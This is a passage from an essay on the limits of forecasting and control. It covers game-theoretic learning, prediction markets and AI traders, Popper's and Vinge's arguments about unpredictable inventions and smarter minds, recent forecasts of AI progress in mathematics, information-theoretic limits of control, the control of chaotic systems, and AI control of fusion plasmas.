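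The main reply to Nachbar is that players don't need to predict every possible strategy. Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, considers a game in which both players gain by showing different sides of their coins. One player's forecasts could fail against an opponent who keeps matching that player's side, but the opponent would give up their own winnings by doing this, so the player can safely ignore such opponents. Norman proves that if players need to predict only strategies that a sensible opponent would use, learning is possible in many games where the players gain by coordinating. It remains impossible in matching pennies, at least for impatient players, because an opponent in that game profits by defeating the other player's forecasts.

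Kang (2026) applies this to AI agents. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* shows that agents built on language models should approach a Nash equilibrium in many repeated games if they infer each other's strategies from past moves and plan ahead. Tests with a small open model in five games, from the prisoner's dilemma to marketing promotions, agreed with the theory. But the proof relies on Norman's condition, so it doesn't cover games like rock-paper-scissors.

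A more ambitious reply also covers matching pennies. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) constructs a set of strategies that includes everything a computer could play and the best responses to it. The construction relies on an imaginary device called a reflective oracle, which answers questions about what programs will do, even programs that consult the oracle. It can avoid contradiction by answering some questions at random. Players who use it learn to predict each other's probabilities.

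Nachbar's theorem does not apply to Wyeth and colleagues' result because their set of strategies includes random ones with no non-random counterpart. Foster and Young's does not apply because payoffs in Wyeth and colleagues' games cannot vary by arbitrary amounts, and the oracle can make two options exactly equal in value. A computer could approximate the oracle as closely as one likes, but nobody could tell how close it had come, so the result shows what is possible without giving real players a method they could use. Much uncertainty also remains. When two such players care mainly about the present round of matching pennies, they end up choosing as if by tossing fair coins, so each knows the other's strategy perfectly but is still one bit uncertain about the next move.

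### Markets

In financial markets, thousands of traders try to predict one another. If they all knew that a share would be worth 10% more tomorrow, they would buy it today until the price had risen by about that much. Good traders thus remove predictable price changes, and the better they are, the more random the remaining changes look. Economists call a market efficient if its prices already reflect the available information.

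However, Grossman and Stiglitz argue in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980) that markets cannot be perfectly efficient, because information takes money and effort to gather. If prices already reflected all of it, nobody could profit from gathering it. Traders would stop, and prices would no longer reflect it. Prices must therefore be wrong by enough, on average, to make gathering information worthwhile. Grossman and Stiglitz call this an "equilibrium degree of disequilibrium".

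Suppose researching a company costs $100, and each trader who does the research makes $1,000 divided by the number who do it. Ten traders will do it, because with an eleventh each would make only about $91. All ten beat the market before costs but only break even after them. If AI cut the cost of research to $1, up to 1,000 traders could afford it, and if all of them did it, each would make $1 before costs. The share price would move closer to the right one, but some error would remain as long as research cost anything.

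AI forecasters have already made money from such errors. The Hindustan Times reported in September 2026 that one of the developers behind Preseen had turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi, the sixth-best return in the site's history. The forecasting company FutureSearch had a $100,000 portfolio on Kalshi that had grown by 6% since June. One founder also said that their company, which Astral Codex Ten identifies as FutureSearch, was beating the stock market by 25%, with bets chosen so that general rises and falls in share prices cancelled out.

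Some of this may be luck, as Alexander says of the stock market result. The Kalshi result drew attention because it was extreme, and nobody reports on the traders who lost their $35. Still, both companies had also done well in forecasting tournaments, and Preseen's bot beat every human in a Metaculus finance contest.

A trader can make large profits with forecasts only slightly better than other people's. Suppose a contract costs 50 cents and pays $1 if some event happens, and a trader knows that the chance is really 55%. The trader's uncertainty about the event is 0.99 bits, compared with 1 bit for someone who takes the price as the probability, and a single contract loses money 45% of the time. But 1,000 such contracts on unrelated events cost $500 and have an expected profit of $50, and the chance of an overall loss is less than one in a thousand.

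Machines have their clearest advantage here. Alexander points out that a person may need hours to find a mistaken price and hours more to decide what to bet, and can then stake only a few thousand dollars before the price corrects. An AI can bet on hundreds of markets a week. It could therefore earn far more than an equally accurate person, so trading profits alone are poor evidence that machines predict better than the best people.

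The same limit on stakes makes such returns hard to repeat. The Preseen developer's money had doubled about every two weeks, and at that rate it would have passed $100 billion in another seven months. When Alexander asked whether he could do it again, the developer said no. He explained that there was only so much easy money on Kalshi, that his AI had already taken it, and that people with similar AIs were starting to compete for the rest.

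Traders on a prediction market win money from each other, so a better forecaster needs worse ones to bet against. There seem to be plenty, judging by the headline of a Wall Street Journal story that appeared in The Currency, *Why almost everyone loses except a few sharks on prediction markets*. Alexander expects that if AI keeps improving, even skilled people will stop making money there, and bots will compete for the money that careless sports fans lose.

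A forecaster's profits can nearly vanish without its forecasts getting any worse. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and careless bettors have set the price of a $1 contract on it at 60 cents. An AI that knows the true chance can expect to make 10 cents per contract. If a second AI learns the same thing, the two bid against each other until the price is perhaps 69 cents, and each can expect to make only 1 cent. Both are as uncertain about the event as the first was without a rival. People who read the price without betting benefit most, because they now get a forecast of 69% instead of 60%.

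## Forecasting inventions and minds smarter than the forecaster

The bidders for that contract at least know what event they are betting on. A forecaster looking decades ahead also has to allow for inventions that nobody has thought of yet. Intelligent agents that keep inventing things may make the future harder for everyone else to predict, even if they can predict more of it themselves.

### Popper's argument

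The philosopher Karl Popper thought that inventions make it impossible to predict the course of history. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) he attacked the belief that history follows laws from which a social scientist could foretell its next stages. He had worked out the main arguments by 1935, but thought that they showed only that the method was fruitless. In the preface, which *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes, he says he has since refuted it "for strictly logical reasons". The refutation is short:

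1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the course of history.

The first premise is hard to deny. Nuclear fission was not discovered until December 1938, so a forecaster in 1935 had little chance of foreseeing a world divided between two nuclear powers. But new knowledge affects some parts of history much more than others, and the conclusion applies only to the parts it affects. Popper accepted this limit, and thought economists, for example, could still predict what would happen under stated conditions.

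A critical discussion in Mises Wire calls the second premise the key step. Popper defends it by arguing that if we could work out today what scientists will discover tomorrow, they would not be discovering it tomorrow. This is true of a discovery's full content, but a forecaster may still know that someone will solve a problem, roughly when, or what would follow from the solution.

Recent mathematics has examples of each. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of seven problems, the Millennium Prize Problems. One is to determine whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed under the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. In September 2026, AI agents at OpenAI proved that it can. The mathematician Martin Hairer told NPR that everyone had agreed this problem would be the next of the seven to be solved (*AI solved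 one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, 2026).

Before the Navier–Stokes problem was solved, there was no agreement on whether the flow always stays smooth or can break down. The mathematician Diego Córdoba, whose work the proof builds on, recalls in Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) that ten years ago nobody believed a breakdown was possible. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company told some groups of agents to prove that the flow always stays smooth and others to prove that it doesn't. A forecaster can therefore expect a problem to be solved while giving even odds to two opposite answers.

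Mathematicians knew many of the consequences of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, before a proof appeared. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026) describes the large number of proofs they had written that work only if the hypothesis is true. When an AI-assisted proof of the hypothesis appeared in November 2026, those results no longer depended on an assumption.

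So Popper's second premise is too strong as he states it, but a weaker version holds. Forecasters can often put probabilities on whether and when someone will answer a question people are already asking. They are much worse at foreseeing ideas nobody has had. Wu tested six leading AI models on 4,760 scientific breakthroughs and reports that they could recognise science but not forecast it.

The argument also depends on who is forecasting. Popper held that no predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods. An agent that is ahead of everyone else can still predict what they will learn. OpenAI's agents found their proof on 5 September and the company published it on the 8th, so for three days its staff knew what other mathematicians were about to learn. Greater intelligence may therefore help an agent predict other people's discoveries, while its own remain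 hard for anyone to predict.

### Vinge's horizon

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge thought this difference would become extreme. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end soon afterwards. He drew an analogy with evolution. Animals often adapt to problems no faster than natural selection allows, but people can try things out in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge argued that machines that did this even faster could design more intelligent machines in even less time, and that beyond that point our present models of the world would stop working.

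If you could predict every decision of an agent more intelligent than you, you could make the same decisions yourself and would be as good at making them as it is. Since you aren't, you must fail to predict some of its decisions.

But Vinge thought people could still foresee something. He wrote that we start the process and are free to set initial conditions that make the results less harmful. This advice makes sense only if someone can predict, at least roughly, which initial conditions lead to better results.

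### Predicting the result without the moves

Yudkowsky's essay *Belief in Intelligence* explains how such a prediction could be possible. An observer can predict that the former world champion Garry Kasparov will beat a much weaker opponent without being able to predict his next move. In another example, a friend drives a visitor to the airport through a city the visitor doesn't know. The visitor has no idea which way the friend will go at each crossing, but expects to arrive at the airport.

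Suppose there are ten crossings with three choices at each. That makes 59,049 possible routes. If they all seem equally likely, the visitor has 15.8 bits of uncertainty about the route but almost none about the destination. If the driver instead chose each turn by rolling a die, the visitor would be just as uncertain about the route but would have no reason to expect to reach the airport.

The visitor can predict the destination only by knowing the driver's goal. If the visitor is 80% sure that the driver is heading for the airport, the visitor can be only about 80% sure of arriving there, however skilled the driver is. Similarly, an observer who didn't know that a strong chess program was trying to lose would confidently predict the wrong result.

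The observer must also know how large the stronger player's advantage is. In chess, the Elo rating system estimates this from past games. If a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½, a player with a lead of D rating points can expect to score

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

In chess, a rating lead of 100 points gives an expected score of 64%, a lead of 400 gives 91% and a lead of 800 gives 99%. The best programs are now so far ahead that top players have stopped playing them. "It's useless because you know the outcome," Kasparov says in Conversations with Tyler's *Garry Kasparov on AI, Chess, and the Future of Creativity (Ep. 22)*. Skill matters much less in some other games, and it gives no advantage against an opponent who tosses a coin.

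Outside chess, an agent may have no record to judge it by. When OpenAI began its effort, it knew exactly what it wanted its agents to do but not whether they could do it, so it tried them on every open Millennium problem. About 100 of the agents then solved a related problem about fluids without friction. The researchers took this as a sign that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target and moved agents to it from the other problems. They had learned something about the agents' advantage but still couldn't have predicted how the proof would go. Such evidence can quickly go out of date. Anthropic described an earlier attempt in 2026 in which its model Claude could not resolve the Riemann hypothesis.

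Predicting that a stronger agent will win also doesn't tell us what else it will do. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, notes that a novice can't imagine every move a strong chess program might make, but knows it won't knock over the board. An agent that can act in the wider world has no comparable limit. Observers might correctly predict that it will reach its goal without knowing how, or what the side effects will be. The visitor in the car can predict arriving at the airport, but not whether they will pass a pharmacy on the way. Yudkowsky's chess example therefore counters Vinge's view on the outcomes an agent is aiming at, but Vinge is still mostly right about the means and side effects.

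### How forecasts of AI progress have fared

Forecasting when machines will reach some level of ability doesn't require knowing how they will do it, so Popper's argument doesn't rule it out. But forecasters have done badly at it, usually by expecting too little progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Todd had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July.

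However, most forecasters correctly expected that AI would have no large effects on economic output or employment by now. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that, in a survey about 2025, the combined forecast was about right on AI test scores, too low on revenue and too high on how much the public would care about AI.

The largest errors were about mathematics. These are forecasts of when AI would solve a Millennium problem or one like it:

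| Forecasters | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024 | about 2054 (median) |
| Panel of AI experts, 2025 | 20.4% chance by 2030 (median) |
| Superforecasters on the same panel, 2025 | 20.5% chance by 2030 (median) |
| 17 Metaculus users, on a question opened in October 2024 | December 2035 (median) |
| Top forecasters, summer 2026 | 5% chance by the end of 2026 |

The first forecast comes from Todd, and the panel's forecast comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. Metaculus (2024) asked its users about a proof produced by an AI working independently and published in a peer-reviewed journal. Astral Codex Ten reports the 5% figure.

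By December 2026, AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem and, together with the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, the Riemann hypothesis. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge released the Riemann proof on 20 November as 17 million lines of code, and that two organisations that specialise in checking such proofs certified it a day later. Only a month earlier, Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, had suggested that people and AI might prove the hypothesis by 2050, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* (2026).

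Some of these forecasts may still score well because of how the questions were worded. The panel's question counted a problem as solved only when the Clay Institute accepted the solution, and the institute waits at least two years after publication. Superforecaster Dan Mayland, who explained his reasoning to the Forecasting Research Institute, noticed this rule and gave only a 2% chance for 2027. He will almost certainly be right, although AI solved two of the problems in 2026. The Clay Institute took seven years to accept the one earlier solution, so even the 2030 question could resolve "no". The 5% forecast presumably referred to the mathematics itself, since the chance for 2026 was practically zero under the Clay rules.

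### Bad luck or a bad method

A forecast of 5% for something that then happens gets a Brier score of 0.90, close to the worst possible. But when a calibrated forecaster gives events a 5% chance, about one in twenty should happen, so a single miss is weak evidence of poor calibration. Many misses in the same direction are harder to interpret.

Astral Codex Ten gives two explanations from people who study forecasting. One is that the misses all come from a single error, underestimating the general pace of AI progress. AI's abilities tend to improve together, so a forecaster who makes that error will be wrong about mathematics, programming and revenue at the same time. Suppose there was a 10% chance of very fast progress, which would cause ten separate events that were otherwise impossible. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would give each event a 10% chance. If the events were independent,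 the chance of all ten happening would be one in ten billion, but because they all depend on fast progress, it is 10%. On this view, forecasters were unlucky about the years from 2022 to 2026, and should expect later errors to be more balanced.

This explanation gets weaker with every year of misses, because forecasters can update. If they corrected fully after each surprise, progress would be slower than they expected about as often as it was faster. Four straight years of faster-than-expected progress would then have a probability of about one in 16. That isn't negligible, and the 2025 survey suggests that the run of misses was broken.

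The other explanation is that the usual method works badly for AI. Good forecasters normally start from how often something has happened before and adjust a little for current conditions. One Millennium problem solved in about 25 years suggests a 4% chance per year, which is close to the 5% forecast, though the forecasters may have reached that figure another way. Mayland thought even 4% was too high a starting point because the problems had been around for about a century on average. But these rates are based on the work of human mathematicians, whereas OpenAI used about 10,000 agents over 88 hours, for a total of up to 100 years of running time.

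Someone reasoning from a general theory might have done better here. The theory most often suggested is that AI improves steadily as companies train it with more computing power. Mayland gave a 40% chance by 2030, about twice the panel's median, mainly because the head of Google DeepMind had said in early 2025 that the company might be a year and a half from solving one of the problems. A rival company solved one about 20 months later. Todd finds that AI company leaders were generally a little too optimistic, and that what they promised in six months took six to 18 months to arrive.

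I think the second explanation is better, but it's easy to pick the right theory afterwards. Herbert Simon, who had helped to show that public forecasts can come true, predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. A forecaster who trusted bold theories about AI over the following decades would usually have been wrong.

Todd made a more modest correction. In early 2025 it was unclear whether AI would keep improving at the previous year's faster rate or return to the older one, and Todd's forecasts were often halfway between the two. Todd had also treated a rise in a test score from 2% to 4% as a small step, though on a steady exponential trend it is as large as a rise from 10% to 20%. Todd corrected both mistakes at the end of 2025 and reports more accurate forecasts since then. AI forecasters seem to have no equally simple correction. Researchers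 at the Forecasting Research Institute told Astral Codex Ten that an AI instructed to assume fast progress raises its estimates on every question about AI without really working out what fast progress would imply.

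## Controlling what cannot be predicted

A forecaster who has misjudged AI progress can only try to forecast better next time, but an agent with some influence over what it forecasts can also watch for errors and correct the course of events. John von Neumann hoped that people would one day manage the weather this way.

### Von Neumann's plan for the weather

Around 1950, the physicist Freeman Dyson heard von Neumann lecture at Princeton on what computers would do for meteorology. Von Neumann expected computers to divide the atmosphere into stable regions, where small disturbances die out, and unstable regions, where they grow. Dyson later summed up the plan as "All stable processes we shall predict. All unstable processes we shall control." People often credit von Neumann with these words, but according to Today in Science History's *Unstable Quotes*, the wording is Dyson's.

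Von Neumann thought that if small disturbances grow, a small push in the right place should be enough to change the weather. Aeroplanes would carry smoke generators to the unstable spots, where the smoke would absorb sunlight and so warm or cool the air. A crew could prevent a hurricane by cooling the right patch early enough. According to ThatsMaths' *Can We Control the Weather?* (2022), von Neumann listed weather modification as a possible result of the research when he sought funding for forecasts on the early computer ENIAC. He expected it to be routine during the 1960s.

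The computers arrived and forecasts improved, but nobody controls the weather. In 2009 Dyson blamed chaos, which von Neumann had not known about. Dyson argued that a small push usually just moves a chaotic system from one unpredictable course to another. This is true of a single push, but an agent can also push repeatedly, measuring the system each time. Physicists had been controlling chaotic systems this way for almost twenty years when Dyson wrote.

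### The dispute about pinball

Heninger made a similar inference in the AI Impacts essay on pinball. Heninger calculated that nobody can predict the ball's path between three disks for more than about a dozen bounces, and concluded that chaos limits how skilled a player can be, because a player who can't predict the ball can't plan a strategy that works consistently. Some people are still much better at pinball than others, and Heninger's explanation is that experts avoid the chaotic parts of the table. They catch the ball on a flipper, then aim it at a ramp that scores points and returns it to the flippers.

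The writer Gwern Branwen replied that this refutes the conclusion. Experts can keep a ball in play for days and stop mainly because they get tired, so the limit on predicting bounces doesn't limit the score. Branwen also asked whether Heninger would have concluded anything different if the limit had been 120 bounces, or 1,200. If not, the calculation was irrelevant to the conclusion.

More generally, Branwen argues that fast correction, good prediction and strong intervention can substitute for one another. An agent that reacts very quickly can manage with poor predictions and weak interventions, while a slow one has to predict well or intervene strongly. Suppose a camera could locate the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre after each bounce, and a magnet could then correct its path. Errors grow about fivefold between bounces, so the ball would reach each disk within about half a millimetre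 of the intended spot, even on the thousandth bounce. Without the magnet, the same camera would allow a forecast of only three or four bounces.

Heninger is right about the simplified game in the essay, where the player launches the ball and can't touch it again while it is between the disks. No amount of intelligence would keep it there for long. Branwen is right that we can infer little from this about scores in real pinball, or about what an agent can achieve if it can choose where and when to act. But some of the replies to Heninger change the game by suggesting that the player use magnets, add flippers or open the cabinet, which requires the right equipment and access. One reader objected that no agent can control a system beyond its ability to predict it. This is partly right, since a controller needs to know something about the system, and in some cases engineers have worked out exactly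 how much.

### What it takes to hold an error down

Suppose an object starts within 1 mm of a target, and its distance from the target doubles every second. If nobody intervenes, the distance after ten seconds is 1,024 times larger, so the object could be about a metre away.

Adding a sensor that reports once a second which side of the target the object is on gives the controller one bit of information per second. Each report narrows the object's possible positions from a range 2 mm wide to one 1 mm wide. The controller then pushes the object half a millimetre towards the target, which centres the 1 mm range on the target. A second later the range has doubled to 2 mm again, so the object is still within 1 mm of the target, and the cycle can repeat forever. If the sensor sends two bits and reports which quarter of the range the object is in, the maximum error halves every second.

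Real systems also have noise. The last column of the table adds a random shock of up to 0.1 mm every second:

| Report each second | Largest error after 10 seconds, no shocks | Largest error after 10 seconds, with shocks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,024 mm | 1,126 mm |
| Which half (1 bit) | 1 mm | 2 mm and rising |
| Which third (1.6 bits) | 0.02 mm | 0.31 mm, falling towards 0.3 |
| Which quarter (2 bits) | 0.001 mm | 0.2 mm |

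One bit per second offsets the doubling but leaves nothing to correct the shocks, so they add up. With two bits, the error stops shrinking at 0.2 mm, where each shock can add as much as the controller removes. Better sensors could lower this limit to 0.1 mm but no further, because no sensor can measure a shock before it happens.

If errors grow by a factor of a at each step, the sensor distinguishes M equal ranges, and shocks are no larger than B, the floor is

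B / (1 − a/M)

*Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system* (Kostina, Peres and colleagues, 2018) proves that M must be at least the smallest whole number greater than a. If the error exactly doubles, M must be at least three. The proof also covers shocks of unlimited size. A fixed scheme would eventually lose the object after a huge shock, so the paper's scheme occasionally uses a bit to check that the object is still within the expected range. If it isn't, the controller stops pushing and searches wider and wider ranges until it finds the object.

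Many systems can go wrong in several directions at once. The controller then needs to receive information at a rate R, in bits per step, of more than

R = Σ log₂ a

where the sum runs over the directions in which errors grow, each with its own growth factor a. Engineers call this the data-rate theorem, and *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) reviews its many versions. If errors double in one direction and quadruple in another, the threshold is 1 + 2 = 3 bits per step. Directions in which errors die out by themselves add nothing. The ball with the magnet needs about 2.3 bits per bounce, because errors grow fivefold.

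This form of the theorem applies to linear systems, in which doubling an error doubles its effect. *Feedback Data Rates for Nonlinear Systems*, by Nair, Evans and colleagues, extends it to a large class of nonlinear systems. To hold such a system at a fixed point, the controller needs the same rate, calculated from how quickly errors grow near that point. The theorem also assumes that the controller knows how the system behaves. *Minimum data rate for stabilization of linear systems with parametric uncertainties* (2014) relaxes this assumption.

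A forecaster needs information for the same reason. To predict the doubling object's position to within 1 mm ten seconds ahead, the forecaster must first measure it about a thousand times more precisely, which takes ten extra bits. A controller that keeps the object within 1 mm for ten seconds also uses ten bits, but it gets them one at a time from a crude sensor. Over 100 seconds, the forecaster would have to know the starting position to within about 10⁻³³ metres, far more precisely than quantum theory allows for any ordinary object, while the controller would need only a hundred readings of "left" or "right". Control succeeds here because the controller can gather information as it goes instead of needing it all at the start.

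### Bits gathered and bits removed

Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, found a more general limit, which they stated in terms of entropy:

entropy removed ≤ most that a blind controller could remove + information gathered

A blind controller acts without measuring the system. Suppose a switch is equally likely to be on or off, and the controller can either flip it or leave it alone. A blind controller can't reduce the switch's one bit of entropy, because the switch stays equally likely to be on or off either way. A controller that measures the switch first can make sure it ends up off. This controller gathers one bit of information and removes one bit of entropy, the most the limit allows.

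If the controller also had a reset button that turned the switch off whatever its position, it wouldn't need to measure the switch's position. Engineers can sometimes build a similar reset into a system. Branwen's example is a pendulum that stands upside down because a motor shakes its pivot very quickly, without measuring anything. But Touchette and Lloyd show that an action that brings different starting states to the same end state must increase entropy somewhere else, usually by releasing heat.

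In a chaotic system, errors may keep growing whichever action the controller takes. A controller that doesn't measure the system then can't hold it in place. To do so, it has to gather at least as many bits of information about the system at each step as the growth of errors destroys.

Touchette and Lloyd also distinguish between observing a system and acting on it. A measurement reduces uncertainty only for those who know the result, while a successful correction reduces it for everyone. Anyone who knows that the two-bit controller is working can predict that the object will be within 0.2 mm of the target next week, without seeing the sensor's readings. But nobody can predict the controller's pushes that far ahead, because they depend on shocks that haven't happened yet. Yudkowsky's drive to the airport likewise has a predictable outcome even though the driver's moves are unpredictable.

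### Controlling chaos

The best-known method for controlling a chaotic system comes from Ott, Grebogi and Yorke (1990), in *Controlling Chaos*. A chaotic system never settles into a repeating cycle, but it keeps passing close to cycles that it would repeat forever if it landed on one exactly. There are typically infinitely many of these cycles, all unstable. The method has four steps:

1. Record the system's behaviour and find some of the cycles. This doesn't require knowing the system's equations.
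2. Choose a useful cycle, and measure how quickly the system leaves it and how it responds to a small change in some setting.
3. Wait until the system happens to come close to the cycle.
4. Adjust the setting slightly so that the system moves back towards the cycle, and repeat this as often as necessary.

Guinn's sequence, in which each number is the square of the previous one minus 1.9, shows how small the adjustments can be. Its simplest cycle is the single number −0.9663, which the rule leaves unchanged. A small deviation from it almost doubles at each step. If the sequence reaches −0.963, the next two numbers are about −0.973 and −0.954, and later numbers soon move far from −0.9663. But if someone subtracts 1.8937 instead of 1.9 just once, when the sequence is at −0.963, the next number is −0.9663. Occasional smaller corrections then keep it there. Someone who controls the sequence this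 way can predict its thousandth number, even though the sequence soon becomes unpredictable without control.

The wait in step 3 may last hundreds of steps if the 1.9 is allowed to change by no more than 0.01, because control then works only when the sequence comes within about 0.005 of the cycle. Ott and colleagues found that smaller permitted adjustments make the average wait longer. Noise can also knock the system off the cycle, and then the wait begins again. In their simulations, the controlled system stayed near the cycle most of the time, and its occasional bursts of chaos became rarer with less noise.

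Ott and colleagues argued that chaos can be useful to an engineer, because small changes to a chaotic system let the engineer choose among many cycles and switch between them. In a system with one stable cycle, similarly small changes alter that cycle only slightly.

*The control of chaos* (Boccaletti, Grebogi and colleagues, 2000) describes the first test of the method, which William Ditto and colleagues carried out in 1990. They clamped the lower end of a thin metal ribbon, 10 cm long, whose stiffness changed with the surrounding magnetic field. A field that varied 0.85 times a second made the ribbon sway chaotically. A light sensor tracked the ribbon's movement at a single height, and a computer made small changes to the steady part of the field. This kept the ribbon in a regular motion for more than 200,000 cycles, or about 64 hours, with adjustments of no more than 9%. The computer worked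 out each correction in about a thousandth of a cycle.

Other researchers controlled lasers, chemical reactions and an electronic circuit. In the circuit, adjustments of about 0.5% were enough to control the simpler cycles, and about 10% the more complicated ones. Researchers also found ways to shorten the wait. In *Using the sensitive dependence of chaos (the "butterfly effect") to direct trajectories*, Shinbrot, Ditto and colleagues (1992) reported the first experiment in which small pushes quickly moved a chaotic system from any starting state to a chosen one. Von Neumann had hoped to do this with the atmosphere. But most of these systems had only a few important variables. In 2000, Boccaletti and colleagues still considered controlling patterns spread out in space, such as turbulent flow, an open problem.

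### Keeping a fusion plasma stable

A tokamak, a ring-shaped machine for nuclear fusion, is harder to control. Its magnets confine a plasma, an electrically charged gas that can be hotter than the centre of the sun. Disturbances in the plasma can grow within a few thousandths of a second. Detailed simulations take days or months to predict its behaviour, according to SciTechDaily's *Princeton AI Tames Fusion Plasma Hotter Than the Sun*, while a whole experiment may last only minutes. The simulations help researchers plan later experiments but are too slow to steer the current one.

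Tokamaks have long used feedback control, usually by estimating the plasma's shape from magnetic sensors and then adjusting the currents in the magnet coils. This works less well when sensors fail or the shape has to change a lot. Researchers have therefore trained controllers by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries many actions, often in a simulator, and learns which ones lead to good results. *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025) describes a controller that works without estimating the shape. It worked on DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego, including during sudden changes in the plasma and at heating levels outside the range it was trained on.

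*A learning system controls plasma shape despite sensor failures* (Sorokin, Stokolesov and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller trained in simulation on 120 plasma shapes from past DIII-D experiments. Its average error was 2.01 cm on shapes it had not trained on. It also tolerated the random loss of 30% of its sensor readings without a backup controller.

Other controllers try to prevent disturbances. *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning* (2024) reports on one that steers the plasma away from conditions in which its magnetic structure can tear. The safe conditions change during an experiment, so a preprogrammed controller has difficulty following them. The learned controller could follow them while keeping the plasma in a high-performance state.

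Nuclear News' *PPPL develops framework for unifying tokamak ML control models* (2026) explains that most such tools began as separate demonstrations. Researchers at Princeton have built a system called PACMAN that lets the tools work together. *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* (2025) describes five successful experiments with it and mentions four more. People set the goals, and PACMAN measures the plasma and adjusts the machine about every 20 milliseconds, whereas a person would take seconds to react.

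PACMAN is still too slow to respond to some disturbances after they appear, because these grow to a dangerous size in less than 20 milliseconds. It therefore includes models that predict certain disturbances before they start, and its developers' main goal is to make it faster. This supports Branwen's claim that prediction can substitute for speed. It also supports the reader who insisted that control requires prediction, although the predictions need to cover only a few features of the plasma for a short time ahead.

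Control of fusion plasma also has limits in practice. Lecture slides by Rea (2026) describe disruptions, in which operators lose control of the plasma. Disruptions happen when operators push the plasma close to its operating limits and an instability begins or the control system develops a fault. The most powerful plasmas are often near those limits, so better control may lead operators to take more risk rather than reduce disruptions.

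### Where control fails

The doubling object also shows how control can fail. Suppose its sensor is perfect but each reading arrives late, while shocks of up to 0.1 mm continue every second. With no delay, the controller can keep the error to 0.1 mm. With a delay of five seconds, the error can reach 6.3 mm, and with ten seconds it can reach about 20 cm, because the shocks keep doubling before the controller receives the readings that show them. The controller has to rely on a forecast during the delay, but it doesn't need to forecast any further ahead. It fails if errors grow too large during the delay to be corrected.

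Physicists face the same problem in systems too fast for the method of Ott and colleagues. *History-dependent control of unstable periodic orbits* proposes calculating each correction one or more cycles before applying it. This gives the equipment time to act, but the controller can't correct for noise that arrives after the calculation.

If the controller can only push weakly, it cannot bring back an object that has moved too far from the target. Suppose there are no shocks and the controller can move the object by at most 5 mm each second. If the object is 8 mm from the target, a push leaves it 3 mm away, which doubles to 6 mm, and the next two pushes can bring it back to the target. If the object is 12 mm away, a push leaves it 7 mm away, which doubles to 14 mm, and after the next two pushes and doublings the distance is 18 mm and then 26 mm. The controller cannot bring the object back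 from more than 10 mm away, however well it understands the object.

An agent that can only push weakly can compensate by acting early. Moving the object by 1 mm now has the same effect as moving it by 1 metre ten seconds from now. But to act early, the agent has to know now which way the object will need to go, so it needs a better forecast.

A controller also needs sensors that can detect errors in every direction in which they grow. If the sensors miss one direction, more data about the others won't help. Sorokin and colleagues' controller could lose 30% of its readings because the rest still gave it enough information about the plasma's shape, but it couldn't have corrected a growing error that affected none of its sensors.

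The weather has all these difficulties. Lorenz argued that the smallest swirls of air grow fastest, so a controller that tried to suppress every disturbance would need sensors and machines almost everywhere, reacting within minutes. Steering only the large patterns would take fewer pushes, but each would have to be very strong or very well aimed. Dropping smoke from aeroplanes isn't strong enough to stop a mature storm, and aiming a weak push days ahead requires a forecast of what the weather would do both with and without it.

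In 2022 Takemasa Miyoshi and Qiwen Sun tested small, repeated pushes in a simulation of a chaotic system that Lorenz had devised in 1963. The system switches unpredictably between two patterns, and their pushes kept it in one of them. But it has only three variables, and Miyoshi and Sun could change all of them directly, whereas nobody can directly change every variable in the atmosphere.

It is hard even to tell whether an attempt to control the weather has worked. From 1962 to 1983, the US government ran Project Stormfury, in which aircraft seeded hurricanes with silver iodide to weaken them. Some weakened, but researchers later learned that hurricanes often go through the same changes naturally. Without a good forecast of what each storm would have done without seeding, they couldn't separate the effect of the seeding from chance.

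People can limit much of the damage from a hurricane without controlling the storm itself. Branwen suggests changing taxes and insurance rules decades in advance, so that they no longer encourage people to build holiday homes on exposed coasts. Governments can do this without knowing when or where a particular storm will land, because past frequencies already show that hurricanes will keep hitting those coasts.

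## How much foresight a good plan needs

If those insurance rules turn out slightly wrong, a later government can change them again. An agent that can keep revising its choices may need to predict only a little way ahead. *Prediction* (Millner and Heyen, 2018; published in the *American Economic Journal: Microeconomics* in 2021) presents a mathematical model for working out how far.

### Plans that can change along the way

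In the model, each period has an ideal setting, such as the output that would earn a firm the most at that month's prices. The firm doesn't know the future ideals. It loses money by being away from the present one, and also by changing its output:

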